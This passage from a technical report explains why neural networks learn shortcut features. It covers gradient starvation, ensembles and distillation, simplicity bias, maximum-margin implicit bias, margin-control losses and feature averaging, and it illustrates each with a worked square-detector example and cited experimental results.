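### The squares again

In the earlier version of the detector, both features counted as 1 when present, and their weights rose together. In a real network, some features produce much larger signals than others. Suppose the detector records a right angle as 3 when present and −3 when absent, records equal sides as 1 or −1, and has no constant term. Every drawing in the trimmed collection then has the same margin, $m = 3w_a + w_e$. Each training step raises $w_a$ three times as much as $w_e$, and $w_a$ is also multiplied by 3 in the score. So if both weights start at zero, the right angle contributes nine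 tenths of the margin throughout training. When the margin reaches 5, $w_a$ is 1.5 and $w_e$ is 0.5. An oblong then scores 4.5 − 0.5 = 4, and the detector gives it a 98% probability of being a square.

If the detector trains for the same time on equal sides alone, with the right angle removed from the data, $w_e$ reaches 2.6. The stronger right-angle feature therefore reduces what the detector learns about equal sides by about four fifths. Training longer helps little. Doubling the time raises the margin from 5 to 5.7, and it would take more than a billion times as long for $w_e$ to reach 2.6. Even then, the right angle would supply nine tenths of the margin, and the detector would still accept the oblong.

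If the 25 oblongs go back into the collection at this point, each has a margin of −4. Their combined pull is therefore about 25, against 6.5 for the other 975 drawings. They push $w_a$ down and $w_e$ up, which is what the detector needs. The fading pull is thus a problem mainly when disagreement cases are missing, very rare, or easy for the network to fit in some other way.

### Gradient starvation

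Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect "gradient starvation". They studied a network with one hidden layer, meaning a single layer of ReLU units between input and output. Every member of the class has one feature, a fraction $q$ of the members also has a second, and neither feature occurs outside the class. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ measure how far the network has learned each feature, and let $k$ be the weight of the hidden unit in the output. The second feature then grows at the rate

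$$\frac{dc_2}{dt} = \frac{q\,k}{1+e^{k(c_1+c_2)}}$$

The first feature appears in the denominator, so progress on it slows progress on the second. Suppose that training stops when every member of the class has a probability of at least $1-\delta$. An input that shows only the second feature then gets a probability of at most

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-q\log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}}$$

If the target is 99.99% and a tenth of the class has the second feature, the limit is 72%. If only a hundredth has it, the limit is 52%, even though the feature never occurs outside the class. The proof assumes a favourable start, in which each hidden unit already responds to only one of the two classes.

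Tachet des Combes and colleagues also brightened all the dogs and darkened all the cats in a set of photographs. A network trained on the altered photographs classified altered test photographs perfectly but got only 43.2% of unaltered ones right. They conclude that the network used only brightness. The result doesn't quite establish that, since the network could have learned a little about whiskers but given brightness more weight.

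The exact form of the slowdown is specific to the cross-entropy loss. Under the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-m)$, the gradient with respect to an example's margin $m$ has constant size until the margin reaches 1, and is zero after that. A second feature then gets no further signal from that example, whereas under cross-entropy it still gets a little.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020), by Pezeshki and a different group of colleagues, gives a more general account. Its first example is a set of points in a plane that form two interlocking crescents, one for each class. A network with 500 hidden units separates them with a curved boundary that follows their shape. If the crescents move apart just enough for a straight line to fit between them, the network uses only the points' horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passes very close to some of the points. Longer training, several standard regularizers,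 another optimizer and other architectures all failed to restore the curved boundary.

For the theory they treat the network as linear in its parameters $\theta$, so that its outputs on the training set are $\hat{y} = \Phi_0\theta$. The matrix $\Phi_0$ holds the derivative of each output with respect to each parameter at the start of training. This approximation, known as the neural tangent kernel, is accurate for extremely wide networks, whose parameters hardly move. With the labels, +1 or −1, on the diagonal of a matrix $Y$, a singular value decomposition gives

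$$Y\Phi_0 = U S V^{T}$$

Each row of $V^T$ is a "feature", the entry $s_j$ on the diagonal of $S$ is its strength, and column $j$ of $U$ lists how much of it each example contains. The network's response to the features is $z = U^T Y\hat{y}$, which adds up the margins of the examples, weighted by how much of each feature they contain. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0$$

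where the star marks the value at the minimum of the loss plus a small penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, on the parameters. In other words, making one feature stronger in the data lowers the trained network's response to the other. The definition concerns the end of training, so it describes more than a delay.

The analysis then replaces the parameters with one number $\alpha_i$ for each example. At the minimum, $\alpha_i$ is exactly the pull $1/(1+e^{m_i})$. These numbers follow

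$$\dot{\alpha} = \eta\left(\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} - \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\alpha\, U S^2 U^{T}\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The matrix $US^2U^T$ makes the pull of one example depend on the pulls of others. Theorem 2 in the paper takes the simplest case, with two features and two groups of examples. The first group contains mostly feature 1 with a trace of feature 2, and the second group the reverse. If feature 1 is the stronger, it starves feature 2. The trace of feature 1 in the second group does part of the work of classifying those examples. That lowers their pull, and they were the main source of learning about feature 2.

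The theorem assumes two classes, a linearized network, and two features with a small overlap. Its "features" also differ from features in the ordinary sense. In the trimmed collection, right angles and equal sides occur in exactly the same drawings, so the decomposition merges them into a single feature and neither can starve the other. The theorem applies to features that divide the examples between them, so they are more like alternative conditions than joint ones.

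Later papers find the same fading in other kinds of model. *Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) studies the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Its attention layers select which parts of the input to combine, and an MLP block turns the result into an answer. The paper proves that the gradient reaching attention is at most a constant times the square root of the loss, multiplied by a factor for how sharply the MLP responds to its input. If the MLP memorizes the training set first, the loss is already small and attention gets little signal for finding the right structure. Because this is only an upper bound, and the MLP's factor can grow during training, the result doesn't determine exactly how fast learning slows.

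*Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) directly measured gradients in models that combine several kinds of data about items linked in a network. The dominant kind of data quickly reduced the shared loss, and the gradient for the weaker visual data then faded. Adding separate training signals sustained that gradient. The architecture caused part of the fading, because the visual signal also weakened as it passed through shared layers.

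### A penalty on the outputs

The remedy in *Gradient Starvation* is spectral decoupling. It drops the penalty on the parameters and penalizes the outputs instead:

$$L = \sum_i \log\left(1+e^{-y_i\hat{y}_i}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \hat{y}_i^2$$

In the linearized model, the equation for the pulls becomes

$$\dot{\alpha} = \eta\left(\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} - \frac{1}{\lambda}\alpha\right)$$

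The matrices $U$ and $S$ no longer appear, so each example's effect on training now doesn't depend on the other examples. Each example has a best margin $m$, which satisfies $1/(1+e^m) = \lambda m$ and is about 3.4 for $\lambda = 0.01$. Training lowers margins above this value and raises those below it. A strong feature can therefore no longer produce very large margins on its own examples while the margins of others remain small.

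The penalty makes the square detector less confident, but doesn't make it rely more on the sides relative to the angle. Every trimmed drawing still raises the right-angle weight three times as much as the equal-sides weight. The penalty stops the margin growing at 3.4. An oblong then scores 2.7, so the detector gives it a 94% probability of being a square instead of 98%.

The paper's own tests were more favourable, because their training sets did contain disagreement cases. The Colored MNIST task is to tell handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Colour agrees with the label in 80% or 90% of the training images, depending on the batch, but in only 10% of the test images. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so accuracy from digit shape alone cannot exceed 75%. Ordinary training scored 23.7% on the test images. Spectral decoupling scored 68.4%, against 73.0% for a network trained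 on greyscale images.

The researchers then erased the digits and left the colour. Both networks got 9.4% of these images right, so the one trained with the penalty had also learned the misleading colour. But its predictions from colour alone were much less confident, and when a digit was present, its shape usually determined the prediction. The researchers had tuned every method on the test images, as the benchmark allows, and say the result shows only what the penalty can do with suitable settings.

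On CelebA, the face dataset with very few blond men, a modified penalty with four settings to tune raised accuracy on the lowest-scoring group from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. A method that uses group labels reached 87.8% on the lowest-scoring group. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under small adversarial changes rose from 30.1% to 67.7%, with no loss on ordinary pictures. This result supports the claim about wider margins but doesn't show which extra features, if any, the network had learned.

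Pezeshki and colleagues don't regard starvation as always harmful. If new data share the dominant feature, ignoring the weaker ones can protect a network from fitting noise. They illustrate the harmful case with a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network can fit the whole book by learning the arrows. In their view, this is a problem only because training then gives the network no further push to learn chess, although the games in the book contain the information.

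### When either feature would do

In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) study how this slowdown affects learning when a class has more than one reliable cue. For example, a network can recognize a car in a photograph by its wheels, headlights or windows. Their simplest model has two classes with two features each. In each class, 80% of the examples show both features, 10% show only the first and 10% show only the second. Most of the theory concerns what a network does with the examples that show only one feature.

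Training goes through two stages:

1. The network quickly learns one feature per class, and chance differences in its starting weights decide which. It now classifies 90% of the training examples correctly: all those with both features, and the half of the rest that show the feature it has learned. Their pull drops to almost nothing.
2. The remaining 10% still have a strong pull, but there are too few of them to teach the network the other feature. It memorizes them instead, using incidental noise in each example.

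Accuracy is then 100% on the training set and 90% on new data, because the memorized noise doesn't recur there. Allen-Zhu and Li prove a general version with many classes for a two-layer convolutional network. If a share $\mu$ of the examples shows only one feature, a trained network's error on new data lies between $0.49\mu$ and $0.51\mu$.

Either feature here is enough to identify the class, so a network that has learned only one makes no mistake when it relies on that feature. It errs by missing examples that lack the feature, as when a network that learned only wheels fails to recognize a car photographed from the front. A detector that accepts oblongs makes the opposite error, a false positive. The multi-view model doesn't describe that error, even though the slowing of learning once examples are classified contributes to both.

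Averaging several networks into an ensemble corrects these misses. Each network learns one of the two features, with equal probability, so the chance that ten independent networks all overlook the same one is 1 in 512. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the error of a large enough ensemble is at most $0.01\mu$. For a class that requires both features, averaging would instead produce an uncertain score. If half the detectors of squares relied on right angles and half on equal sides, their scores for an oblong would roughly cancel, but the ensemble would not have learned that both are necessary.

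Distillation transfers the benefit to a single network by training it to reproduce the ensemble's output, not just the label. For example, a car's headlights may look slightly like a cat's eyes. In the model, an image of that car contains the cat-eye feature at a tenth of its usual strength. The ensemble has learned every cat feature, so its scores for car and cat are in the ratio 2 to 0.1. A single network that has learned only the ears as a cat feature gives 2 to 0. It already classifies the image correctly, so training on the label "car" alone would give it almost no gradient. But its cat score doesn't match the ensemble's 0.1, and it can remove that mismatch only by learning the eyes. The theorem bounds the distilled network's error at $0.01\mu$ also.

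Distillation can help even when the teacher is a single network of the same design (self-distillation). The student learns the teacher's feature from the teacher's output and may learn another from its own random start. This is like combining two networks in an ensemble, and the error is provably at most $0.26\mu$.

Allen-Zhu and Li report the following accuracies on CIFAR-100 for two image networks of different sizes.

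| Method | ResNet-34 | ResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|
| One network, average of ten | 71.66% | 81.51% |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 76.85% | 84.69% |
| One network distilled from the ensemble | 73.74% | 83.81% |
| One network distilled from another single network | 73.14% | 83.56% |
| Several networks trained jointly as one large network | 68.88% | 81.83% |

The separate networks all fitted the training set almost perfectly, and their test accuracies varied by less than half a point, so a few bad runs don't explain the ensemble's gain. Size alone doesn't explain it either, since training the same networks jointly produced little or no gain. (For the larger design, the joint version combined only four networks.) But the smaller distilled network recovered only about two fifths of the ensemble's advantage, far less than the theorem suggests.

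In another test, the researchers gave new networks only an eighth of the channels from a trained network's internal signals. One small ResNet's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 70.8%, while an ensemble's fell only from 80.3% to 78.8%. So the signals needed to recognize most images were present several times over. This supports the multiple-views idea, but it doesn't show that an ordinary network learns just one view.

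These experiments also raise a difficulty for the linearized theory of gradient starvation. When Allen-Zhu and Li repeated them with linearized networks, joint training beat the ensemble, and distillation didn't transfer the ensemble's gain. On CIFAR-100, one type of linearized network scored 31.9% as a single model, 38.3% as an ensemble, 41.5% with joint training and 31.4% after distillation. The order in which a network learns features matters more in an ordinary network because it can develop new ones, while a linearized network can only reweight the features it starts with.

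Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Self-Distillation*, question the multi-view explanation. If each student adds features to its teacher's, repeated self-distillation should produce steadily better students. Over three rounds on CIFAR-10, a ResNet18's accuracy rose from 95.57% to 95.80%, then fell to 95.58% and ended at 95.62%. They also found that an ensemble always outperformed the student distilled from it. They suggest that self-distillation works by leading the student to a flatter minimum, a region where small changes in the weights hardly affect the loss.

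The objection has some merit, but the differences are a few tenths of a percentage point over three runs. With stronger data augmentation and one choice of settings, accuracy did rise in every round, from 97.15% to 97.44%. Flatness also does not explain everything. On a dataset of house numbers, the first student was more accurate than its teacher (95.94% against 95.23%), yet its minimum was slightly sharper on both measures Pham and colleagues used. The evidence that ensembles learn different features is stronger than the evidence that self-distillation works in the same way.

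### Which feature comes first

In the multi-view model, the two features are equally easy to learn, and which one the network learns depends on chance. When features differ in complexity, the network usually learns the simpler one, a tendency called simplicity bias. Several proofs explain this bias for small networks, although each uses a different definition of "simple".

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, follow training from very small starting weights. All margins are then close to zero, and every example has a pull of 0.5. For a hidden unit with input weights $v$, growth depends on

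$$G(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\phi(v, x_i)\,y_i$$

where $\phi(v,x_i)$ is the unit's response to example $i$. $G$ is large in size when the unit's response tracks the label closely across the whole training set. Units that point in the directions where $|G|$ is greatest grow fastest, and the others remain negligible. Adding more hidden units doesn't add more such directions. So the choice of features happens before any example's pull has faded, and fading then makes it hard for other features to catch up.

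Their proof covers data that no straight boundary can separate. For one family of such data, they also show that the bias becomes stronger late in training. This result depends on an assumption about a four-unit network, and they checked the assumption by experiment. They suggest that features from the middle of training may be more useful on new kinds of data than those from the end, and their experiments on images support this.

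*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) proves a more extreme result about the end of training. The input coordinates are independent of one another given the label. On one coordinate, a single threshold separates the classes. On each of the others, one class occupies the middle and the other lies on both sides, so a single threshold isn't enough, but at least one of these coordinates also determines the label perfectly. The trained network uses only the coordinate with the single threshold, however many of the others would have worked. Replacing all the others with values from a different example leaves the output unchanged, so the simple coordinate is sufficient for the model in the sense used in this report.

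The theorem requires an infinitely wide network, suitable starting weights, training that converges and a wide enough gap between the classes on the simple coordinate. Such a network approaches the maximum-margin solution, so it ends up relying on that single coordinate, however long it trains. Morwani and colleagues acknowledge gradient starvation as a possible cause of simplicity bias in linearized networks but find its conditions hard to interpret. Their own conditions are easier to check but require a very tidy dataset.

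In these datasets, the neglected features were sufficient on their own to predict the label. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) instead study a label that depends on two features together. These features are two coordinates, each +1 or −1, and the label is positive when their signs differ and negative when they match (the "exclusive or", or XOR). Neither coordinate alone predicts the label. A third coordinate is not part of the label's definition but agrees with the label on most examples. The remaining coordinates are noise.

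The analysis covers a two-layer ReLU network with both layers trained by ordinary gradient descent on small batches, and it does not linearize the network. After a brief phase in which the hidden units settle on a sign, the network's response to the shortcut grows exponentially. Large margins on most examples then slow all further learning, and the XOR response stays small. By the time the network would have learned XOR if the shortcut had been absent, its accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the shortcut is right and to 0% where it is wrong.

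That result requires disagreement cases to become vanishingly rare as the number of coordinates grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns XOR when these cases remain a fixed share of the data. This fits the oblong calculation, since a misclassified example keeps nearly its full pull on the weights. However, the network retains the shortcut and develops separate groups of units for the shortcut and for XOR. The theorem doesn't carry over directly to ordinary joint conditions such as "a right angle and four equal sides", which are easier to learn than XOR because each feature is informative alone.

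The delay follows a more general pattern. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) describes how two-layer networks learn features one at a time. The loss plateaus before each new feature, then drops suddenly as the network learns it. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more study of training itself, reviews evidence that networks first use differences between class averages, then correlations between pairs of features, and only later more complex statistics. In the XOR data, the shortcut's average differs between the classes, while the first two coordinates differ only in their correlation. But the paper also raises the possibility that networks actually prefer patterns that occur often, and that simple patterns may just be common in the data people collect.

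### How far the explanation reaches

*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of simplicity bias for a loss in which every example has the same pull at every margin, so the fading pull of classified examples cannot be the only cause. In the proof's setting, one class forms a cluster on the left of a plane, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one high and one low. The best boundary is bent and uses both axes, but gradient descent learns a straight vertical boundary that ignores height, because the horizontal feature produces the larger gradient throughout training.

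The result also depends on the optimizer. Adam, a widely used alternative to plain gradient descent, divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of its recent size. Vasudeva and colleagues analyse its simplest form, which uses only the sign of the gradient and so moves every weight by the same amount. This version learns both axes and has a lower error on new data than gradient descent does. For the detector of squares, it would raise $w_a$ and $w_e$ equally, and the equal sides would supply a quarter of the margin instead of a tenth. That reduces the imbalance, but an oblong would still get a 92% probability of being a square.

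In experiments with ordinary losses, Vasudeva and colleagues found that Adam did better than gradient descent on six datasets with misleading cues. But Adam made no difference in the crescents experiment in *Gradient Starvation*, so whether it helps seems to depend on the data. The proofs for plain gradient descent don't necessarily apply to networks trained with other methods.

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) makes a similar comparison for Muon, a newer optimizer. In deep networks without ReLUs, trained on squared error, gradient descent learns the components of the solution one by one, from strongest to weakest. An idealized form of Muon learns them all at the same speed, so the weaker ones finish first because they have less far to go. According to the paper, this is not clearly an improvement, because learning simple components first can act as a useful curriculum, and faster learning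 may come with greater reliance on spurious features.

Some of the bias may not come from gradients. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) cites findings that gradient-free optimizers also favour simple solutions. One proposed reason is that simple solutions take up far more of the space of possible weights, so any search is more likely to land on one. If so, changing the loss or the optimizer would weaken the preference but not remove it.

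The amount of training data also affects which features a network learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) models learning as the search for the shortest description of the training labels. The description consists of a rule and whatever the rule fails to predict, so a more complex rule is worth having only if it shortens the second part by more than it lengthens the first. In the paper's experiments, networks moved from simple shortcuts to complex features as the training set grew, in the same order as an ideal compressor would.

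In the first collection, which has 25 oblongs, the right-angle rule leaves about 145 bits of the labels unexplained in 1,000 drawings and 1,450 in 10,000. Once the collection is large enough, adding the equal-sides condition saves more bits than it takes to state. In the trimmed collection, the right-angle rule explains every label, so a second condition only makes the description longer, however many drawings there are.

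## Theory of margins: how evidence from several features is added up

A classifier can use every relevant feature and still accept an input that lacks one of them. The detector whose signal for a right angle was three times as strong as its signal for equal sides had learned something about sides, but it still gave an oblong a 98% probability of being a square. It added the evidence from both features, and the right angle outweighed the unequal sides.

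The two weights in that example stayed in a 3 to 1 ratio throughout training. For a wide class of models, a theorem gives the ratio that gradient descent approaches in the long run.

### Where gradient descent ends up

Training data are linearly separable if some weighted sum of the features has the correct sign on every example. The cross-entropy loss then has no minimum, because once every margin is positive, doubling all the weights always lowers the loss further. The weights grow without limit, and only their proportions can settle. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that after $t$ steps the weights are

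$$w(t) = \hat{w}\log t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat{w} = \arg\min_w \lVert w\rVert^2 \ \text{ subject to } \ y_n\, w\cdot x_n \ge 1 \ \text{ for every example } n$$

where $y_n$ is the label, +1 or −1, and the remainder $\rho(t)$ grows much more slowly than $\log t$. The vector $\hat{w}$ is the maximum-margin solution: of all the weights that give every example a margin of at least 1, it has the smallest sum of squares. The result holds for any starting weights, provided that the steps are small enough.

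Training moves the weights toward the maximum-margin solution because correctly classified examples contribute less to the gradient as their margins grow. At a large margin $m$, an example's contribution is weighted by about $e^{-m}$. As the weights grow, the gaps between margins grow too, so the examples with the smallest margins soon account for nearly all of the remaining gradient. The weights end up as a weighted sum of those examples, which is the condition that the maximum-margin solution satisfies.

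For the trimmed squares, every drawing imposes the same constraint, $3w_a + w_e \ge 1$. The weights $w_a = 0.3$ and $w_e = 0.1$ meet it with a sum of squares of 0.10. Using the right angle alone takes a weight of 1/3, which gives a sum of squares of 0.11, and using the equal sides alone takes a weight of 1, which gives a sum of squares of 1. A feature with a strong signal needs only a small weight, so the solution relies mostly on that feature but still gives the other some weight.

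After $t$ training steps, the loss has fallen in proportion to $1/t$, but the weights approach their final proportions slowly, with the remaining distance shrinking only as $1/\log t$. Going from a thousand steps to a million reduces the loss a thousandfold but only roughly halves that distance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as growth in the size of the weights with a slow rotation towards the maximum-margin direction.

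Other training methods minimize other measures of the weights' size. Soudry and colleagues note that boosting, which adjusts one weight at a time, tends towards the smallest sum of absolute values. For the squares that means weights of 1/3 and 0, so a boosted detector would ignore the sides. Soudry and colleagues also say that Adam changes which solution training tends towards, but Puli and colleagues, whose experiment is described below, cite later proofs that Adam tends towards maximum-margin solutions too. The result can depend on a small constant in Adam's formula, because once the gradients have shrunk well below that constant, Adam's steps are proportional to the gradient, as in ordinary gradient descent.

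The theorem also has versions for networks. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) reports the same bias in deep networks without nonlinear units, under an exponential loss. According to *Position*, later work extended the result to "homogeneous" deep networks, in which multiplying all the parameters by a number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. In small networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR photographs, the margins kept growing relative to the size of the weights after the training error reached zero.

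### When a sum can express a requirement

A weighted sum can require both features if its constant is low enough. Whether training finds such a constant depends on the drawings. The table gives the maximum-margin solution for three collections of drawings, with contributions scaled so that a square scores 1.

| Drawings in the collection | Right angle | Equal sides | Constant | Score of an oblong | Score of a rhombus |
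|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares and figures with neither feature | ±0.9 | ±0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| The same, with oblongs | 0 | ±1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| The same, with oblongs and rhombuses | ±1 | ±1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

In the first row, nothing pushes the constant below zero. Without a constant, the scores of an oblong and a rhombus are exact opposites, so the detector must accept one of them unless both scores are zero. In the second row, the detector ignores the right angle, although it is a necessary condition, because equal sides alone now classify every drawing and no other solution is smaller. Only the third collection produces the rule "A and B".

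The number of oblongs makes no difference to these solutions. Each example imposes a constraint and repeating it changes nothing, so one oblong and one rhombus would be enough in the limit. A few disagreement cases may not be enough for a model trained on photographs. This detector has only two features and can fit an oblong in only one way, whereas a photograph contains thousands of incidental details that a model can use to fit an awkward example.

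### A shortcut beside a perfect feature

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, study what happens when a model has that freedom. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A shortcut $z$ equals the label with probability $\rho$ and its opposite otherwise. The input is

$$x = [\,B z,\; y,\; \delta\,]$$

where $B$ scales up the shortcut and $\delta$ is a list of random numbers unrelated to the label. The second coordinate is the label itself, so a model that used only this "stable" feature would never make a mistake. The shortcut adds no information to it.

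The experiment set $B$ to 10 and used 300 coordinates, 298 of them noise. The shortcut matched the label in 90% of the 1,000 training examples and 10% of the test examples. After 50,000 passes through the data, a linear model classified every training example correctly, with a loss of around $10^{-9}$, but its test accuracy was below 40%. Its accuracy was about 90% on test examples where the shortcut matched the label and about 30% on the rest.

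About 100 training examples were disagreement cases, and the shortcut alone would have misclassified all of them. The model fitted them partly by using their noise, which does not recur in new examples.

A simplified version shows why this can need smaller weights than the stable feature, which is perfectly predictive. It has 3,000 noise coordinates and 1,000 examples, of which only ten are disagreement cases. The stable feature alone needs a weight of 1, with a square of 1. The shortcut needs a weight of only 0.1, with a square of 0.01, to give 990 examples a margin of 1. It leaves the other ten at −1, so the noise has to add 2 to each. The model can do this by setting its noise weights to a small multiple of the sum of the ten noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. Each vector overlaps strongly with itself and hardly at all with the rest, so the squares of these weights add up to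 only about 0.013. The same weights slightly disturb the margins of the other 990 examples, and correcting for that roughly doubles the total, which is still far below 1.

Puli and colleagues prove a general version. Let $n$ be the number of training examples, $k$ the number of disagreement cases and $d$ the number of coordinates. There are constants $C_1$, $C_2$ and $N_0$ such that if

$$n > N_0, \qquad 0 < k < \frac{n}{10}, \qquad d \ge C_1 k\log(3n), \qquad B > C_2\sqrt{d/k}$$

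then, with probability at least $1 - 1/(3n)$, the shortcut contributes more to the maximum-margin score than the stable feature does. The model then gets at most half of new disagreement cases right, because their scores centre on a negative number.

The second result concerns overparameterization (having more parameters than training examples), which earlier work had named as one cause of shortcut learning. Puli and colleagues show that the shortcut can dominate even when $d$ is smaller than $n$, as it was in their experiment. But the condition on $d$ still applies, so there must be many noise coordinates relative to the number of disagreement cases. With $k$ near 100 and $d$ at 300, the experiment meets that condition only if $C_1$ is below about 0.38, so the theorem doesn't clearly cover it.

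Simplicity bias doesn't explain this failure, since both features are equally simple. Puli and colleagues add that their data violate an assumption behind the theory of gradient starvation. The stable feature is sufficient on its own, so the model isn't ignoring one of two conditions that must both hold. The experiment is still relevant to such cases, because the model kept relying on the shortcut even though a tenth of the training examples contradicted it.

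### Making margins uniform

In these data, a model that relies on the shortcut has larger margins where the shortcut is right than where it is wrong. A model that relies only on the stable feature has the same margin everywhere. Puli and colleagues prove that when there are more examples than coordinates, the stable feature alone is the only linear solution with equal margins on every training example. (This takes at least one disagreement case, which a sample of 1,000 is practically certain to contain.)

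They therefore propose "margin control", a family of losses that fall as the margin grows up to some threshold and rise again beyond it. One of them multiplies the margin $m$ by a factor that shrinks as $m$ grows:

$$\ell = \log\left(1 + e^{-m\,(1-\sigma(m/T))}\right), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

This loss is lowest at a margin of about $1.28\,T$, where the user chooses $T$. A second loss reflects the margin back once it passes a threshold, and a third adds a logarithmic penalty on large outputs. The fourth is spectral decoupling, which *Gradient Starvation* proposed with a different justification.

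The researchers tried all four on CelebA and two other datasets. In Waterbirds, the model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear against water. In CivilComments, it has to detect toxic comments, and toxicity correlates with mentions of certain demographic groups. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the lowest-scoring group. The first figure in each pair is for settings chosen using group labels, and the second is for settings chosen without them. Just Train Twice and Correct-n-Contrast first train an ordinary model, use its behaviour to guess the groups, and then train a second model.

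| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.8 / 57.5 | 70.8 / 69.1 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2 / 53.3 | 71.7 / 71.7 | 69.9 / 53.4 |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 81.1 / 67.8 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 68.8 / 61.4 |
| Margin control, range of four losses | 79.4–82.8 / 70.3–76.7 | 75.9–80.5 / 74.5–78.7 | 67.8–69.9 / 65.6–67.8 |

Margin control beat ordinary training in every comparison, and its lead over the two-stage methods was clearest without group labels. However, each figure is an average of only two runs, and one of those for ordinary training (72.8 on CelebA) has a standard deviation of 9.4 points.

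The CelebA result for ordinary training also varied by more than 20 points depending on the learning rate and weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights during training. Puli and colleagues suggest that large values of these two settings keep margins from growing and so imitate margin control, which seems plausible. The best model came from the 13th pass through the data, when the loss was still around 0.4 in both groups. In practice, then, ordinary training may stop long before it reaches the maximum-margin solution, so the table is better evidence for the remedy than for the theorem.

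The remedy works better for a class with one perfect feature than for a class with joint conditions. It cannot help with the trimmed squares, because their margins are equal whatever the weights. When oblongs are added, it selects only the equal-sides feature. When both oblongs and rhombuses are added, no weighted sum of the two features and a constant gives equal margins, because a figure that lacks both features scores lower than a figure that lacks only one. A network could still equalize the margins by computing a new feature that is present only when both original features are.

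Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, dispute that the margin is the whole explanation. They analyse a linear network trained with squared error, a loss that penalizes a margin for being too large as well as too small. Their data form clusters, each with some spread around its centre, and the shortcut determines which clusters are large. When the centres are at right angles to one another, the weight on the direction of cluster $k$ has size

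$$\frac{\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert}{v + \pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data, $\mu_k$ its centre and $v$ the average variance within clusters. Take centres of length 1, with 45% of the data in one cluster and 5% in another. If $v$ is 0.001, the two weights are almost equal. If $v$ is 1, the larger cluster has more than six times the weight of the smaller.

Lim and colleagues then prove that as the penalty in spectral decoupling becomes very strong, a linear network's decision boundary approaches the squared-error boundary. The preference for the shortcut can therefore survive even when the penalty keeps margins small. This doesn't contradict the theorem on uniform margins. Equal margins are attainable in Puli's data because the stable feature is exactly +1 or −1, but not in Lim's data, where examples vary within each cluster. Most real features vary from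 one example to the next, so Lim's assumption is probably more realistic.

### Averaging over many features

A different group of theories predicts that gradient descent will use many features at once, and that this will make the classifier fragile. These theories concern data in which each class has several subtypes, each with its own feature. A class of "vehicles", for example, might consist of cars, ships and aeroplanes, and an item needs only one of their features to belong to the class.

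Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, study two-layer ReLU networks trained on such clusters, whose centres are nearly at right angles to one another. They rely on the maximum-margin result for homogeneous networks, which is weaker than the linear version. It guarantees only that the network approaches a stationary point of the margin problem, which may not be the best solution. They prove that every network at such a point classifies new examples well, but that a single small shift, added to or subtracted from each input, changes its answer on nearly all of them. This holds for any width, so a wider network would not help. Yet they construct a network, with one unit for each cluster, that withstands much larger shifts.

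Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, give two explicit classifiers that make the difference easy to calculate. Suppose there are 100 clusters, 50 in each class, with centres of length 1 at right angles to each other. The averaging classifier adds up the features of the 50 positive clusters and those of the 50 negative clusters, then compares the two totals. At the centre of a positive cluster, the positive total is 1 and the negative total is 0.

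Lowering each positive feature by 0.01 and raising each negative one by 0.01 brings the positive and negative totals both to 0.5, so the answer is about to change. The input still has its own cluster's feature at 99% of full strength, and the shift has a length of 0.1. In general, with $K$ clusters, a shift of length $1/\sqrt{K}$ is enough to reach this point. A classifier that responds to each cluster separately, and ignores small amounts of the other clusters' features, withstands shifts of up to about 0.71 however many clusters there are.

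Min and Vidal conjectured that gradient descent on ordinary ReLU networks finds the averaging classifier. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proves this under somewhat different conditions. Each hidden unit's weights approach a nearly equal mixture of all the cluster centres in one class. The proof requires cluster centres exactly at right angles to each other, very small starting weights, a fixed output layer and a number of dimensions that grows at least as the tenth power of the number of clusters. With ten clusters, that could mean billions of dimensions, but an experiment with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions showed the same averaging.

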